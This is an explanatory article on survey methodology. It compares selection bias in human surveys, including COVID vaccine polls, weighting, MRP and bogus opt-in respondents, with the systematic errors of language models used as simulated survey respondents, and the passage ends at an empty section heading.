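Researchers can rarely calculate a survey's selection bias, because they rarely know the true answer. COVID-19 vaccination in the United States was an exception, because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted the doses. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (2021), compared this count with three online surveys that asked adults whether they had received a first dose. The last column below gives each survey's overestimate in mid-May 2021, with the range that would result if the CDC's count were off by 5% in either direction.

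| Survey | How it found people | Responses | Overestimate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | Invitations in the Facebook feeds of a random selection of active users | 250,000 a week | 17 (14 to 20) |
| Census Household Pulse | Texts and emails to randomly selected households with known contact details | 75,000 every two weeks | 14 (11 to 17) |
| Axios–Ipsos | An online panel that Ipsos recruited by mail from random addresses | 1,000 a wave | 4.2 (1 to 7) |

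In April 2021, the Delphi–Facebook survey estimated the vaccination rate no more accurately than a random sample of fewer than ten people would have. Its 95% intervals were too narrow to see on a graph and far from the true rate. The intervals from the Axios–Ipsos survey contained the CDC figure in ten of eleven waves.

The surveys also recruited people differently. The Census Bureau had a phone number or email address for only about 81% of households. Ipsos gave tablets and internet access to panel members who had none. Only 21 of the 995 people in one March wave belonged to this group, but leaving them out raised the estimated vaccination rate by half a percentage point. The Axios–Ipsos question was also worded differently, so recruitment may not explain the whole gap between the surveys.

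The errors grew from a few points in January to their May levels, so the two large surveys exaggerated the speed of the vaccination campaign as well as its reach. Bradley and colleagues note that this can happen even if people's willingness to respond never changes. If vaccinated people always respond 1.5 times as often as others, the survey shows 7.3% when 5% of adults have had a dose, an error of 2.3 points. When half have had one, it shows 60%, an error of 10 points. A constant difference in response rates therefore does not guarantee a constant error in points, so the bias may not cancel out when a researcher measures change over time.

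Similar errors appeared in India. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares the Indian part of an international survey, which had a median of 25,000 responses, to a survey by the polling firm CVoter, which had a median of 2,700. The larger survey overestimated vaccination by an average of 37 percentage points, and the smaller one by 14.

Small samples can also be inaccurate, however. Bradley and colleagues checked three other small or medium-sized online surveys, and two of them missed the CDC figure. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* covers 34 German surveys of vaccination among adults under 60. Their estimates ranged from 10.7 points too low to 17.8 points too high. The median error was 9.8 points, and chance could not plausibly explain the errors in 29 of the surveys. The American and Indian comparisons show that a large sample cannot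 make up for poor recruitment, and the German comparison shows that poor recruitment is common.

### Random panels, opt-in samples and election polls

Vaccination may have been an unusually hard subject to survey, since people who follow health advice may also be more willing to answer surveys. Mercer and Lau (2023), in *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples*, tested a broader set of questions for Pew Research Center. They gave the same questionnaire to six samples of about 5,000 American adults each. Three samples came from panels that recruited members by sending invitations to random addresses, and three came from commercial opt-in sources. They compared the answers with government benchmarks on 28 subjects, such as voting, health, work and family life.

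The average absolute error was 2.6 points for the random panels and 5.8 for the opt-in samples. With 5,000 people the standard error is below one point, so chance explains little of either figure. The three random panels had similar errors of 2.3, 2.5 and 3.0 points, even though only 1.4% to 7% of the people originally selected answered. This fits the covariance formula, in which a low response rate does little harm when responding is nearly unrelated to the answers.

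A sample's selection bias differs between questions and groups because the covariance does, and averages don't show how large the differences are. The opt-in samples overestimated the share of adults who had received food stamps by 16 points and underestimated the share who had worked for pay in the previous week by 12. But they were better at estimating turnout in the 2020 election. Two of them came within one point, while all three random panels were eight or nine points too high, because people who answer surveys for Pew and similar organisations also tend to vote. The opt-in samples' average error was 11.2 points among adults aged 18 to 29 and 2.6 among those aged 65 and over. The random panels' average error for the younger group was 3.6.

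Election polls show how much error stated margins leave out. *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, 2018) compared 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of campaigns with the results of 608 American state-level races between 1998 and 2014. The polls' root mean squared error was about 3.5 points, roughly twice what most of the stated margins implied. Because squared errors add up, the sampling error that pollsters calculated accounted for only about a quarter of the total squared error. A stated margin of three points is therefore better read as closer to six.

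Polls of the same race also tended to miss in the same direction, by about two points on average. Averaging ten polls reduces their separate chance errors but not this shared error. Recruitment explains only part of it, because some voters change their minds in the last weeks and pollsters have to guess who will vote.

*Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error in Election Polls* (2024) proposes a margin that also covers bias, defined as the square root of the maximum mean squared error. But this maximum depends on how much the people who didn't respond might differ from those who did. If 2% of people respond, half of them say yes and nothing is known about the rest, the true share could be anywhere from 1% to 99%. As Meng points out, the sample cannot narrow this range because everyone in it responded.

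The researcher has to supply a limit from outside. If supporters respond k times as often as others and the sample shows a share m, then the true share is

p = m / (m + k(1 − m))

Suppose the sample splits 50–50 on a question, and the researcher is confident that neither side is more than 1.5 times as likely to respond as the other. Selection alone then allows a true share between 40% and 60%. Adding the usual 95% margin for chance widens the range to 27–73% with 50 people, and to 38–62% with 2,000. These ranges depend on the assumed limit of 1.5, but under that assumption the 1,950 extra interviews reduce only the error from chance and leave the 40–60% range from selection unchanged.

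### What weighting can and cannot repair

Weighting corrects a sample that contains too many people from one group. Each respondent's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. In the example below, overall support for a lower voting age is again 40%, and the sample contains three times as many young adults as it should.

| | Share of population | Support | Share of sample | Weight |
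|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young adults | 20% | 60% | 60% | 1/3 |
| Older adults | 80% | 35% | 40% | 2 |

Without weights, the expected result is 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 35% = 50%. With weights, it is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 35% = 40%, which is correct. Weighting also increases the chance error, because the estimate depends heavily on the few older people. Statisticians approximate this effect by scaling the weights to average 1, then dividing the sample size by one plus the variance of the weights. Here the variance is 0.67, so 50 weighted people have about the same chance error as 30 unweighted ones. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues found that the standard errors of some leading election polls should be 30% larger to allow for weighting.

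Now suppose instead that supporters in both age groups are 1.5 times as likely to respond as opponents, perhaps because the subject interests them more. The unweighted result is again 50%, but supporters make up 69% of young respondents instead of 60%, and 45% of older ones instead of 35%. Weighting by age now gives 0.2 × 69.2% + 0.8 × 44.7% = 49.6%, which removes less than half a point of the ten-point bias.

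Statisticians call the groups that a researcher weights by cells. If each cell counts for its correct share of the population, p, the bias that remains is

bias after weighting = Σ p × (selection bias within the cell)

Weighting removes this bias only if, within each cell, the people who respond hold the same views on average as those who don't. Using more cells makes that more plausible, because young men with degrees in one region, for example, are more alike than young adults in general. But two sexes, four age groups, four levels of education, four ethnic groups and 50 states make 6,400 cells, so a sample of 1,000 people would leave most of them empty.

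Multilevel regression with poststratification, or MRP, lets researchers use many cells with limited data. The researcher first fits a statistical model that predicts people's answers from their characteristics. A cell with many respondents gets an estimate close to their actual answers, while a cell with few or none gets an estimate that relies more on similar cells. For example, the estimate for older women with degrees in Vermont draws on older women elsewhere and on other people in Vermont. In the second step, poststratification, the researcher multiplies each cell's estimate by the cell's population, adds up the results and divides by the total population.

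Wang, Rothschild and colleagues, in *Forecasting elections with non-representative polls* (2015), tried the method on a poll run on the Xbox gaming platform during the last 45 days of the 2012 presidential campaign. They collected 750,148 interviews from 345,858 people, whose mix of ages and sexes was very different from the electorate's. After adjustment, the poll produced accurate forecasts, often faster and more cheaply than traditional polls.

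The result shows that a skewed sample can be useful, but it offers limited help to someone surveying 50 acquaintances. Campaigns & Elections' *Forecasting with non-representative polls* attributes the success of the adjustment to the huge sample and to repeated interviews with the same people. If only 1% of the Xbox players had been older women, the sample would still have included about 3,500 of them. A campus sample of 50 might include none, and the model's estimate for older women would then come entirely from other people's answers. Elections also suit the method because party and past vote predict how most Americans will vote, while there may be no equally good predictor of opinions on an unfamiliar policy.

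MRP is also no better than ordinary weighting at removing bias within cells. The only older women in the Xbox data were those who used an Xbox, and we can't tell from the number of older women in each state whether the others think differently. Relying on similar cells doesn't help either, because every cell contains only Xbox users. *Survey Statistics* (2026) notes that the usual uncertainty calculation for MRP assumes no error from coverage, nonresponse, measurement or a badly specified model.

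The vaccine surveys show how large the remaining bias can be. Delphi–Facebook weighted its answers by age, sex and location but not by education, and its weighted sample still underrepresented people without a college degree by nearly 20 points. People without a degree were less likely to be vaccinated, which explains part of the error. But the Census Household Pulse did weight by education and race, and its May estimate was still 14 points too high.

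Bradley and colleagues also took the Axios–Ipsos data from March and weighted it only by age and sex, much as Delphi–Facebook had done. The resulting estimate was two points too high, compared with eleven for Delphi–Facebook's, so most of the difference between the two surveys came from whom they reached rather than how they weighted the answers. Mercer and Lau's panels similarly overestimated turnout by eight or nine points even after weighting by voter registration and volunteering, presumably because registered people who answer surveys vote more often than registered people who don't.

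### Fake and AI-written answers

So far, every respondent has been a real person who answers honestly. Opt-in surveys pay a small reward for each completed questionnaire, which attracts "bogus respondents" who collect the reward without trying to answer truthfully. Mercer and Lau found that 8% of their opt-in respondents said yes to at least 10 of 16 yes/no questions, many of which were about uncommon circumstances, compared with 1% of respondents on the random panels. Between 6% and 9% of the opt-in respondents also reported receiving at least three of the four government benefits listed, when the true figure is 0.1%.

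These answers distort estimates of rare things the most. If 8% of respondents say yes to everything and the rest answer honestly, a behaviour with a true rate of 1% appears to have a rate of 8.9%, while a policy with 50% support appears to have 54%. Many bogus respondents also claim to be young or Hispanic, possibly because they think researchers are looking for those groups. Among opt-in respondents who said they were Hispanic, 19% gave at least ten yes answers.

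Weighting can't remove this error and may add to it. If a sample has half as many young adults as it should, the weights double the influence of everyone who claims to be young, including people who are lying about their age.

Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, tested three ways of removing bogus respondents from an opt-in survey of 11,114 American adults in November 2024, shortly after the presidential election. The first used trap questions about things that almost nobody could truthfully claim, such as using an invented social network called Fizzypress or having visited the International Space Station. One in ten respondents said they had been to the space station. The second used a commercial prescreening service, CloudResearch's Sentry, to look for careless answers and signs of technical fraud before the survey began. The third kept only people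 who gave a name and address that matched a national voter file.

| | No screening | Trap questions | Prescreening | Voter file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents kept | 11,114 | 9,151 | 5,745 | 3,977 |
| Yes to at least 10 of 15 questions | 7% | 1% | 2% | 12% |
| Irrelevant, nonsensical or AI-written comments | 12% | 7% | 5% | about 12% |
| Average advantage of the option listed first (points) | 7 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
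| Kamala Harris's lead over Donald Trump (points) | 0 | 3 | 6 | 7 |

On most measures, trap questions did nearly as well as prescreening or better, and they discarded far fewer people. Matching to the voter file made the sample worse. About half of the respondents declined to give their name and address, so they couldn't be matched, but they were mostly genuine. Only 3% of them gave ten or more yes answers, compared with 12% of those who agreed. Some bogus respondents also gave details that matched a real voter, though the details weren't necessarily their own.

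The last row of the table shows two errors cancelling. Trump won the election by about two points, so the unscreened sample was closer to the result than any of the cleaned ones. Its genuine respondents included too many Harris supporters, but its bogus respondents leaned towards Trump. Those who gave ten or more yes answers favoured him by 30 points. In Mercer and Lau's survey, similar respondents claimed to have voted for Joe Biden in 2020 by margins of 34 to 51 points, so bogus respondents may name whoever won. Removing bad data can therefore make an estimate less accurate if the bad data was offsetting a selection bias.

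Some of the answers probably came from a language model. Respondents had to write one thing they wanted politicians to know about their situation, and about 1% of the answers looked chatbot-written. The methodology of Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* lists unusually formal language and phrases such as "As an AI" among the signs. The researchers used GPT-4o to sort the answers, and it agreed with human coders 89% of the time overall. But they added the category for AI-written answers after the human coding, so that figure is little evidence of how well GPT-4o recognised them. A respondent with a better model or a better prompt would have gone undetected. The survey is also two years old, so 1% is a weak estimate for late 2026.

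AI-written answers bring machine bias into a human sample. Suppose 40% of real people support a policy, a model would answer yes 70% of the time, and the model writes 10% of the survey's answers. The survey will show 43% support on average, and more interviews from the same source won't bring that average closer to 40%. Pew considers panels that recruit offline at random generally immune to bogus respondents. Interviewing 50 acquaintances in person also avoids them, whatever the sample's other faults.

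Contaminated surveys also cause problems as benchmarks, because the more often respondents let a model answer for them, the more accurate that model appears. In the same example, the model's true error is 30 points, but its error measured against the contaminated survey would be 27.

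## Measuring systematic error in a model's answers

The selection bias of a human sample depends on who took part. A language model has no participants, so a researcher can measure its bias only by running it repeatedly, varying the prompt and comparing its estimates with real people's answers.

### Splitting the error into parts

Let θ be the true share for one question and t the model's estimate from one run. Then

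t = θ + a + b + e

The average bias, a, is the model's mean error across all the questions a researcher might ask. The question-specific bias, b, is the model's bias on a given question minus a, so it averages zero across questions. The Monte Carlo error, e, differs from run to run and averages zero across runs.

In the voting-age example, true support is 40%. Suppose one run gives 53% and many runs average 52%. That run's Monte Carlo error is +1 point, and the total bias is +12 points. If the model overstates support for policies by two points on average, a is +2 and b is +10.

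The average bias across questions depends on which answer to each the researcher counts. A left-leaning model would overstate support for a higher minimum wage and understate support for lower taxes. Those errors cancel if the researcher counts "support" on both questions, but add up if the researcher counts the left-wing answer to each.

Some of the question-specific bias may come from the prompt. If the model estimates 58% when "yes" is listed first and 46% when "no" is listed first, averaging the two orders gives 52%, and each order shifts the estimate six points from that average.

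| Procedure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Run the same prompt many times | Monte Carlo error |
| Reorder and reword the options | The part of the question-specific bias that depends on the prompt |
| Compare many questions with benchmarks | The average bias (the mean of the errors) and the rest of the question-specific bias (their spread around the mean) |

Repeating and rewording a prompt costs little because it requires no answers from real people. But researchers can detect a bias shared by every run and wording only by comparing the model's answers with a benchmark.

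### Repeating runs and varying the prompt

If s is the standard deviation between runs of the same prompt, the average of R runs has a Monte Carlo error of s/√R. Some researchers try to avoid this error by setting the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks among possible answers, to zero. The model is then meant to return its most likely answer every time, even if another was almost as likely. This hides variation without making the estimate more accurate, and runs can still differ. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites tests at temperature zero in which differences in computing infrastructure alone gave accuracy scores a standard deviation of up to nine percentage points.

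Runs on a single day also miss changes to the model over time. Bisbee and colleagues used early versions of ChatGPT to simulate ratings of social groups and found that the same prompt gave significantly different results over a three-month period.

Results can be consistent across repeated surveys and still be wrong. Jahn, Klinke and colleagues repeated a survey about plant-based meat in three weekly waves, using three human samples from the online panel Prolific and 21 simulated datasets from ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. *Consistently Wrong*, a post on their research centre's blog (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), summarises the results. When a single prompt generated a whole batch of respondents, the simulations passed 59% of the checks for consistency between waves. A two-stage method, which first created a varied set of personas and then expanded it, raised this to 86%, close to the human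 samples' 87%.

Agreement with the human answers improved much less, and the average score stayed below 0.50 in nearly all the simulated conditions. Jahn and colleagues showed that the simulations differed from the members of Prolific, an opt-in panel whose members may differ from consumers in general. Still, the result shows that consistency cannot substitute for a benchmark.

Varying the prompt usually deserves more of the budget than repeating it. Let ω be the standard deviation between versions of a prompt. If a researcher runs each of V versions R times, the average has a variance of

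ω²/V + s²/(VR)

Suppose ω is six points, s is two points and the researcher sends 100 requests. If all 100 use one version, the typical error from the choice of wording and variation between runs is 6.0 points. It falls to 1.9 points with ten versions sent ten times each, and to 0.6 with 100 versions sent once each. With a single version, the usual standard error would be 0.2 points, one-thirtieth of the typical error, because it counts only the variation between runs.

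Messing developed a fuller version of this formula for evaluations of AI systems, including those in which one model grades another's output. In his simulations, the usual 95% intervals contained the truth less often as the number of test items grew, because extra items do not reduce the error from the choice of prompt or grading model. The largest source of error depended on the task. On one safety test, the choice of grading model accounted for 43.8% of the variance and the wording of the prompt for less than 0.5%. He recommends a small pilot study to find out which choices matter before spending the rest of the budget.

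### Comparing many questions with benchmarks

To measure the remaining bias, the researcher averages the model's estimates over runs and prompt versions for each of K questions, then subtracts the benchmark figure for that question. The mean of the K differences estimates the average bias. Their variance, minus the variance due to the benchmark's sampling error and any remaining Monte Carlo error, estimates the variance of the question-specific bias. If τ is the square root of that variance, the estimate of the average bias has a standard error of about τ/√K. With a τ of nine points and 16 questions, the standard error is more than two points. A researcher with only a handful of questions can therefore detect large errors but cannot tell whether the model has a small average bias.

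The benchmark should date from after the model's training. Otherwise the model may have memorised the published results, and its accuracy on them would be weak evidence of its accuracy on new questions. Election forecasts meet this condition. Verasight tested simulated voters on the 2026 Senate races, and they did worse than the polling averages.

The researcher also has to choose the prompt before seeing the benchmark. Suppose 50 prompts are equally good, and the error of each on any question is random with a standard deviation of ten points. Each prompt has an 8% chance of landing within a point of the benchmark. If the errors are independent, there is a 98% chance that at least one of the 50 will. A researcher who reports only that prompt can claim an error below one point, but the prompt's typical error on the next question will still be ten points. Real prompts share some of their errors,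 which makes the effect smaller but doesn't remove it.

In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Jamie Cummins measured how much simulated results can vary with the choice of set-up. His 252 set-ups combined nine models with different temperatures or levels of reasoning effort, amounts of demographic detail and ways of presenting the questions. The correlation between belief in a just world and racial preferences was 0.26 among the real participants but ranged from −0.40 to 0.78 in the simulations. The closest estimate, 0.24, came from GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1. Raising the temperature to 1.5 changed it to −0.18, and lowering it to 0.5 changed it to zero.

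Cummins also split the human sample into random halves and tested whether each simulation set-up came closer than one half did to the correlation in the other. On average, 45.4% of the set-ups came closer. But at least one did in 99.7% of the splits, so a researcher who picked a set-up after seeing the results could almost always report that simulated people were better than real ones. The set-up that most often came closer gave the model no demographic information, so its success can't be evidence that the model can predict how different kinds of people answer.

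Less obvious kinds of selection can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Morris and colleagues kept the benchmark answers out of their prompts, but they compared several versions of their method on the same 16 questions. Asking the model to reason step by step cut the average error from about 8.0 points to 6.7. Their prompt also listed DC statehood, budget trade-offs, third-party reform and deportation as subjects that many Americans have never considered, and all four were among the test questions. The final error of 6.6 points may therefore be slightly lower than the method's error would be on new questions.

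A researcher comparing prompts can choose one using one set of questions and report its error on another. Averaging over a set of prompt versions chosen in advance also leaves less room for selection. In Messing's tests on AI benchmarks, such designs reduced the range of scores a developer could obtain through selective reporting by about 43%.

### Bias that changes direction

Researchers already had two competing accounts of how models answer opinion polls when Boelaert and colleagues studied the question. One, the "representativity" thesis, is that a model can stand in for the population. The other, the "social bias" thesis, is that it answers like one part of the population, such as the Western, educated and well-off people whose writing dominates its training text.

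Social bias would make the errors predictable. If a model answered like educated Westerners, its answers should resemble theirs on every question, and a researcher who knew how that group differed from everyone else could predict the direction of each error. *Biais Humain, Biais Machine* (Ollion, 2024), a talk by one of the study's authors, describes how the researchers tested this by asking several models a battery of questions and comparing the answers with those of different populations.

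The results fitted neither account. According to the preprint of *Machine Bias*, the models reached "only a small region of social space" on each question. Their answers to any single question varied little and resembled those of one kind of person, but that kind changed at random from one question to the next. Ivetta and colleagues read this as contradicting the idea that models mainly reflect the views of dominant groups. Boelaert and colleagues concluded that models could not yet replace people in research on opinions and attitudes. They tested models from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the bias may have changed since.

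In the decomposition, machine bias means that a is small and τ is large. The invented errors below, in percentage points, show why a constant correction is useless in that case.

| | Model with a steady lean | Model with machine bias |
|---|---|---|
| Error on question 1 | +10 | +12 |
| Error on question 2 | +6 | −6 |
| Error on question 3 | +9 | +9 |
| Error on question 4 | +7 | −7 |
| Average error | +8 | +2 |
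| Typical error | 8.2 | 8.8 |
| Typical error after subtracting the average | 1.6 | 8.6 |

The two models are about equally inaccurate, but subtracting the average error removes most of the first model's error and almost none of the second's. This correction can increase the error on a new question. Subtracting an average taken from K other questions changes the expected squared error from a² + τ² to τ² + τ²/K, which is an improvement only if a² is greater than τ²/K. For example, if there is no average bias (a = 0), τ is 10 points and K is 4, the typical error rises from 10 points to 11.2.

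A correction can work better if the known question is closely related to the new one. The published abstract of *Machine Bias* describes a bias that varies by topic, whereas the preprint describes one that varies by question. If the errors on two questions about the same topic have a correlation of r, and there is no average bias, subtracting the known error from the new estimate changes the expected squared error from τ² to 2τ²(1 − r), which is an improvement only if r is above 0.5. Subtracting r times the known error is safer because it leaves τ²(1 − r²), which is never more than τ². But a researcher needs real answers to several questions on the topic to estimate r.

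Other studies have also found an average bias. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) reports that models asked to answer as a "typical person" gave answers like those of Catholic European countries. Naming another country in the prompt moved the answers only part of the way towards that country's. The answers also varied much less than human answers, which agrees with the low variance Boelaert and colleagues found.

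*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) scored 840 responses by three leading models to personal dilemmas, covering ten countries, against the World Values Survey. The responses were on average 0.76 points too individualist on the study's scale, but the bias was +1.85 for Nigeria, +0.82 for India and −0.43 for Japan. Subtracting 0.76 everywhere would almost eliminate the error for India, but Nigeria's would still be +1.09 and Japan's would grow to −1.19. The individualist bias was also stronger on dilemmas about marriage and gender roles, and reversed on those about authority at work. The models were giving advice rather than simulating survey answers, so the numbers may not apply to a silicon sample.

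These results suggest that social bias and machine bias are a matter of degree. A researcher can estimate a and τ for a given model and subject, and correct for the average bias if it is large enough to matter.

### Models that describe opinion better than they sample it

A silicon sample relies on each simulated answer being a random draw. If people with a certain background have a 70% chance of saying yes, then about 70 of 100 personas with that background should say yes. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested whether models can do this. When they asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it returned 42 in 78% of 200 calls. When they told it not to pick 42, it returned 37 in 52% of calls. Asked to choose A with 70% probability and B with 30%, it chose A every time.

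Raising the temperature couldn't solve the problem. A model gives each possible answer a score, and if the top two scores differ by g, the odds of the leading answer over the second at temperature T are e^(g/T) to one. On some of the tasks g was more than 14. A gap of 14 gives odds of about 1.2 million to one at a temperature of 1, and about 1,100 to one at 2, the highest setting OpenAI allows. A 70–30 split needs odds of about 2.3 to one, which would take a temperature of about 16.5.

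Jang and colleagues traced much of the problem to instruction tuning, which trains a model that continues text to follow requests. They compared three small open models before and after this training, measuring the total variation distance between the requested probabilities and the models' actual answers. The average distance was 0.19 to 0.20 before instruction tuning and 0.34 to 0.54 after it. Further training on computer code, without instructions, did not increase the distance. These results make sense if instruction tuning rewards a model for giving the single best answer, which most users want but which represents a divided population poorly.

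GPT-4o could still state the requested probabilities almost perfectly, but the prompt contained them, so a test on real opinions is more informative. The researchers took 100 questions with five-point answer scales from Pew surveys and had GPT-4o answer each as 100 different personas. The average distance from Pew's results was 0.46. Asking GPT-4o once for the percentage of people choosing each option reduced the distance to 0.22. Personas that matched Pew's respondents did no better than the original ones, so the choice of personas didn't cause the gap.

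GPT-4o answered 100 combinations of persona and question 50 times each, and gave the same answer every time for 57 of them. These repeats have almost no Monte Carlo error, which a researcher might take as a sign of precision.

This failure could produce much of what Boelaert and colleagues call machine bias. Suppose a model correctly estimates that 55% of people support one policy and 45% support another, but every persona gives the more likely answer to each question. Simulated support is then 100% for the first policy and 0% for the second, which is 45 points too high and 45 points too low. The errors are large, the answers don't vary, and the direction of each error depends on whether the model's estimate is above or below 50%.

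This problem can't be the whole explanation, because asking for percentages avoids it and the distance was still 0.22. Pew published the surveys before GPT-4o came out, so the model may have memorized some results and could describe new opinions less accurately. But the descriptions were more accurate than the personas even on subjects GPT-4o knew less well. On the 25 questions it described least accurately, the distance was 0.34 for the descriptions and 0.49 for the personas.

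For projects that need an answer from each simulated person, Jang and colleagues suggest randomly changing the order of the options, the wording of the question and the position of the persona in the prompt. This reduced the distance from 0.46 to 0.36 at no extra cost, while changing only spaces, punctuation and the opening words did not reduce it. The random changes also raised the correlation across questions between the simulated and real gaps between Democrats and Republicans from 0.57 to 0.68, so the added variation wasn't just noise.

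### The order and labels of the options

Models can respond to the position or label of an option as well as its content. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) put 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a large annual survey by the US Census Bureau, to 43 models ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They recorded the probability of each answer and repeated the questions with the options in different orders.

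For a question with k options, a model that ignores labels should choose "A" with a probability of 1/k, averaged over all the orders. The researchers defined A-bias as the difference from this figure:

A-bias = P(A) − 1/k

Every model had a substantial A-bias, which was strongest in small models. Once the researchers averaged over the different answer orders, models without instruction tuning split their answers almost evenly on every question. They did this both for sex, which divides the US population almost equally, and for whether the respondent had given birth in the past year, to which most Americans answer no.

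Both results can arise if, for example, a model chooses "A" 80% of the time regardless of what it stands for. Its estimate of support is then 80% when "yes" is option A and 20% when "no" is option A. Averaging the two removes the effect of the labels, but the resulting 50% contains no information about opinion.

An even split can also make a model seem to represent a particular group. If 52% of one group and 80% of another support a policy, a model that always estimates 50% appears to share the first group's views. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that this explained much of the apparent similarity between models and certain groups in earlier research. Their results are now mainly of historical interest, because most of the models they tested were small or had no instruction tuning, and the answers of the largest instruction-tuned ones were already starting to come closer to the census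 results.

Order effects persisted in later models, though not always in the same direction. *QSTN* (2025) reports that nine models all favoured the last option. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, chose an answer more than 20 times as often when it was at the end of the list as when it was at the start, while larger models were less affected. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the answer scale changed a small model's average answer by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. Telling the model to answer as a persona didn't prevent this.

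*GYROval* (2026) concludes from a review of such studies that the effect is clearly large but its direction is disputed, so researchers can't correct for it by subtracting a standard amount. According to the review, the only workable remedy when a company provides only a model's text output is to change the order of the options. It cites an experiment by Brucks and Toubia in which GPT-4 chose the option in one position up to 91.67% of the time, and the bias disappeared only when they combined all 32 versions of the prompt.

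Averaging a model's answers over orders need not produce an even split if the model contains information about the population. When Jang and colleagues varied the prompts of two open models, the combined answers moved closer to the percentages those models gave when asked directly, and ended up closer to them than to an even split.

### Exaggerated and flattened group differences

In their September 2026 tests for Pew Research Center, Chapekis and colleagues found that synthetic respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some answers look nearly universal. Both patterns would follow if each synthetic respondent gave its group's most likely answer. If 55% of young adults and 45% of older adults support a policy, the simulated shares would be 100% and 0%, turning a 10-point gap into a 100-point gap. If 80% of every group supports it, the simulation would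 show unanimous support.

Morris and colleagues saw similar exaggeration in the first of their four studies for Verasight, in which GPT-4o-mini answered as personas based on 1,500 real respondents. The estimate of President Trump's overall approval was only about four points off. But the model overstated Black respondents' disapproval of him by 15 points, according to the technology news site Futurism. On a question about local zoning rules, it put the less popular position ahead and gave almost no "don't know" answers.

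In the fourth study, by contrast, simulated Republicans were not right-leaning enough and simulated Democrats were not left-leaning enough. The average error was 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents, compared with 6.6 for the whole population. That study asked GPT-5.4 for the probability of each answer rather than a single choice, which avoids the exaggeration that comes from always picking the most likely answer. Errors in the statistical guesses about each person's party, ideology and past vote may also have pulled some simulated Democrats' answers towards the middle by giving them an unlikely mix of traits, such as a conservative ideology or a vote for Trump.

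Errors in opposite directions can cancel. In *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), they leave the average exact but distort the gap between two groups, so a researcher has to check each group against a benchmark. The Pew and Verasight results show that a standard correction for "exaggerated" groups would be risky, because it would make groups that are already too similar even more alike.

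### Adding simulated people

When Morris and colleagues increased the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000, the overall error and the errors for groups barely changed. The group errors stayed at around 11 points by party, 7.5 by race and 7.2 by age and education. Chance could not have explained much of the error even with 500 people. If each simulated person had given a single answer to an evenly split question, the standard error would have been 2.2 points, and answers given as probabilities vary less than single answers.

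Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in showing that simulations fall short. But this particular result follows from the mathematics of bias, and Bang and colleagues' finding that repeated requests hardly improve accuracy supports it.

The researchers also estimated how much error a real poll would have had. They repeatedly drew 1,000 people from their pool of about 15,000 interviews and compared each draw with the full pool. The simulation's error was close to that of these polls on Trump's approval rating and people's voting intentions for Congress, but much larger on most other questions. In an earlier Verasight study of 52 questions, on subjects including health care, education and technology, the average error was 14.5 points with 2,000 simulated people.

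Giving the simulated people current news made most estimates worse, because the simulated people treated the national picture in the briefing as an instruction and became too alike. Combining GPT and Claude barely changed the overall error, which suggests that the two models share many of their errors. Bang and colleagues cite evidence that agreement between models can hide shared errors.

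## A direct test of small human samples against six models

In October 2025, Ivetta and colleagues set out to test the hypothesis that a model's bias is larger than the selection bias of an imperfect human survey. If so, even a small or unrepresentative group of people would come closer to the population than a model would. The results support the narrower claim that the models they tested were usually less accurate than a few people drawn at random.

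### How the experiment worked

The human answers came from wave 7 of the World Values Survey, which ran from 2017 to 2022. Ivetta and colleagues used answers to 15 of its questions from Argentina, China, the United Kingdom and the United States. Five ask how often a household had gone without necessities such as food or shelter, or felt unsafe from crime at home. The others cover personal finances, views on the economy, and whether policies such as taxing the rich to subsidise the poor are essential to democracy. Nine questions use a ten-point scale, five use a four-point scale, and one has three options.

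The researchers tested six models, three of which anyone can download. They wrote a persona for each combination of age, sex, education, social class and country. They prompted the models in Spanish for Argentina and in Mandarin for China, using the survey's official translations.

They then combined the four countries and compared each model's average answer to each question with the human average. For each question they ran an analysis of variance, which tests whether several groups could share the same average. They followed it with Tukey's test, which compares the averages in pairs and adjusts for the number of comparisons.

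To test small samples, they drew people at random from the survey data and checked whether those people's average was closer to the full survey's average than the simulated one was. The share of cases in which the people come closer is the human-closer ratio. If x̄ is the average answer of n people, t the model's average and θ the benchmark, then

human-closer ratio = P(|x̄ − θ| < |t − θ|)

The researchers also calculated this ratio for demographic subgroups of the survey, such as men with a particular level of education.

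### Results

In 94.4% of the 90 comparisons (six models on 15 questions), the model's average differed significantly from the human one. But statistical significance depends on the number of answers as well as the size of the error. The four national surveys have about 9,000 respondents in total. If a model gave 1,000 answers that varied as much as the human ones, Tukey's test would detect a difference of about 0.1 standard deviations, which is also the typical error of a random sample of 100 people. A model could therefore differ significantly from the human average and still be as accurate as that sample.

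A sample of one random person came closer than the simulated data in 47.5% of cases, and a sample of two did in 60.8%. The share passed 86% with 16 people and reached 97.6% with 128.

Most demographic subgroups also came closer than the models more than half the time, including some with only three members, such as upper-class people with a primary education. Ivetta and colleagues concluded that selection bias distorts survey estimates less than machine bias does.

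### What the curve implies about the models' errors

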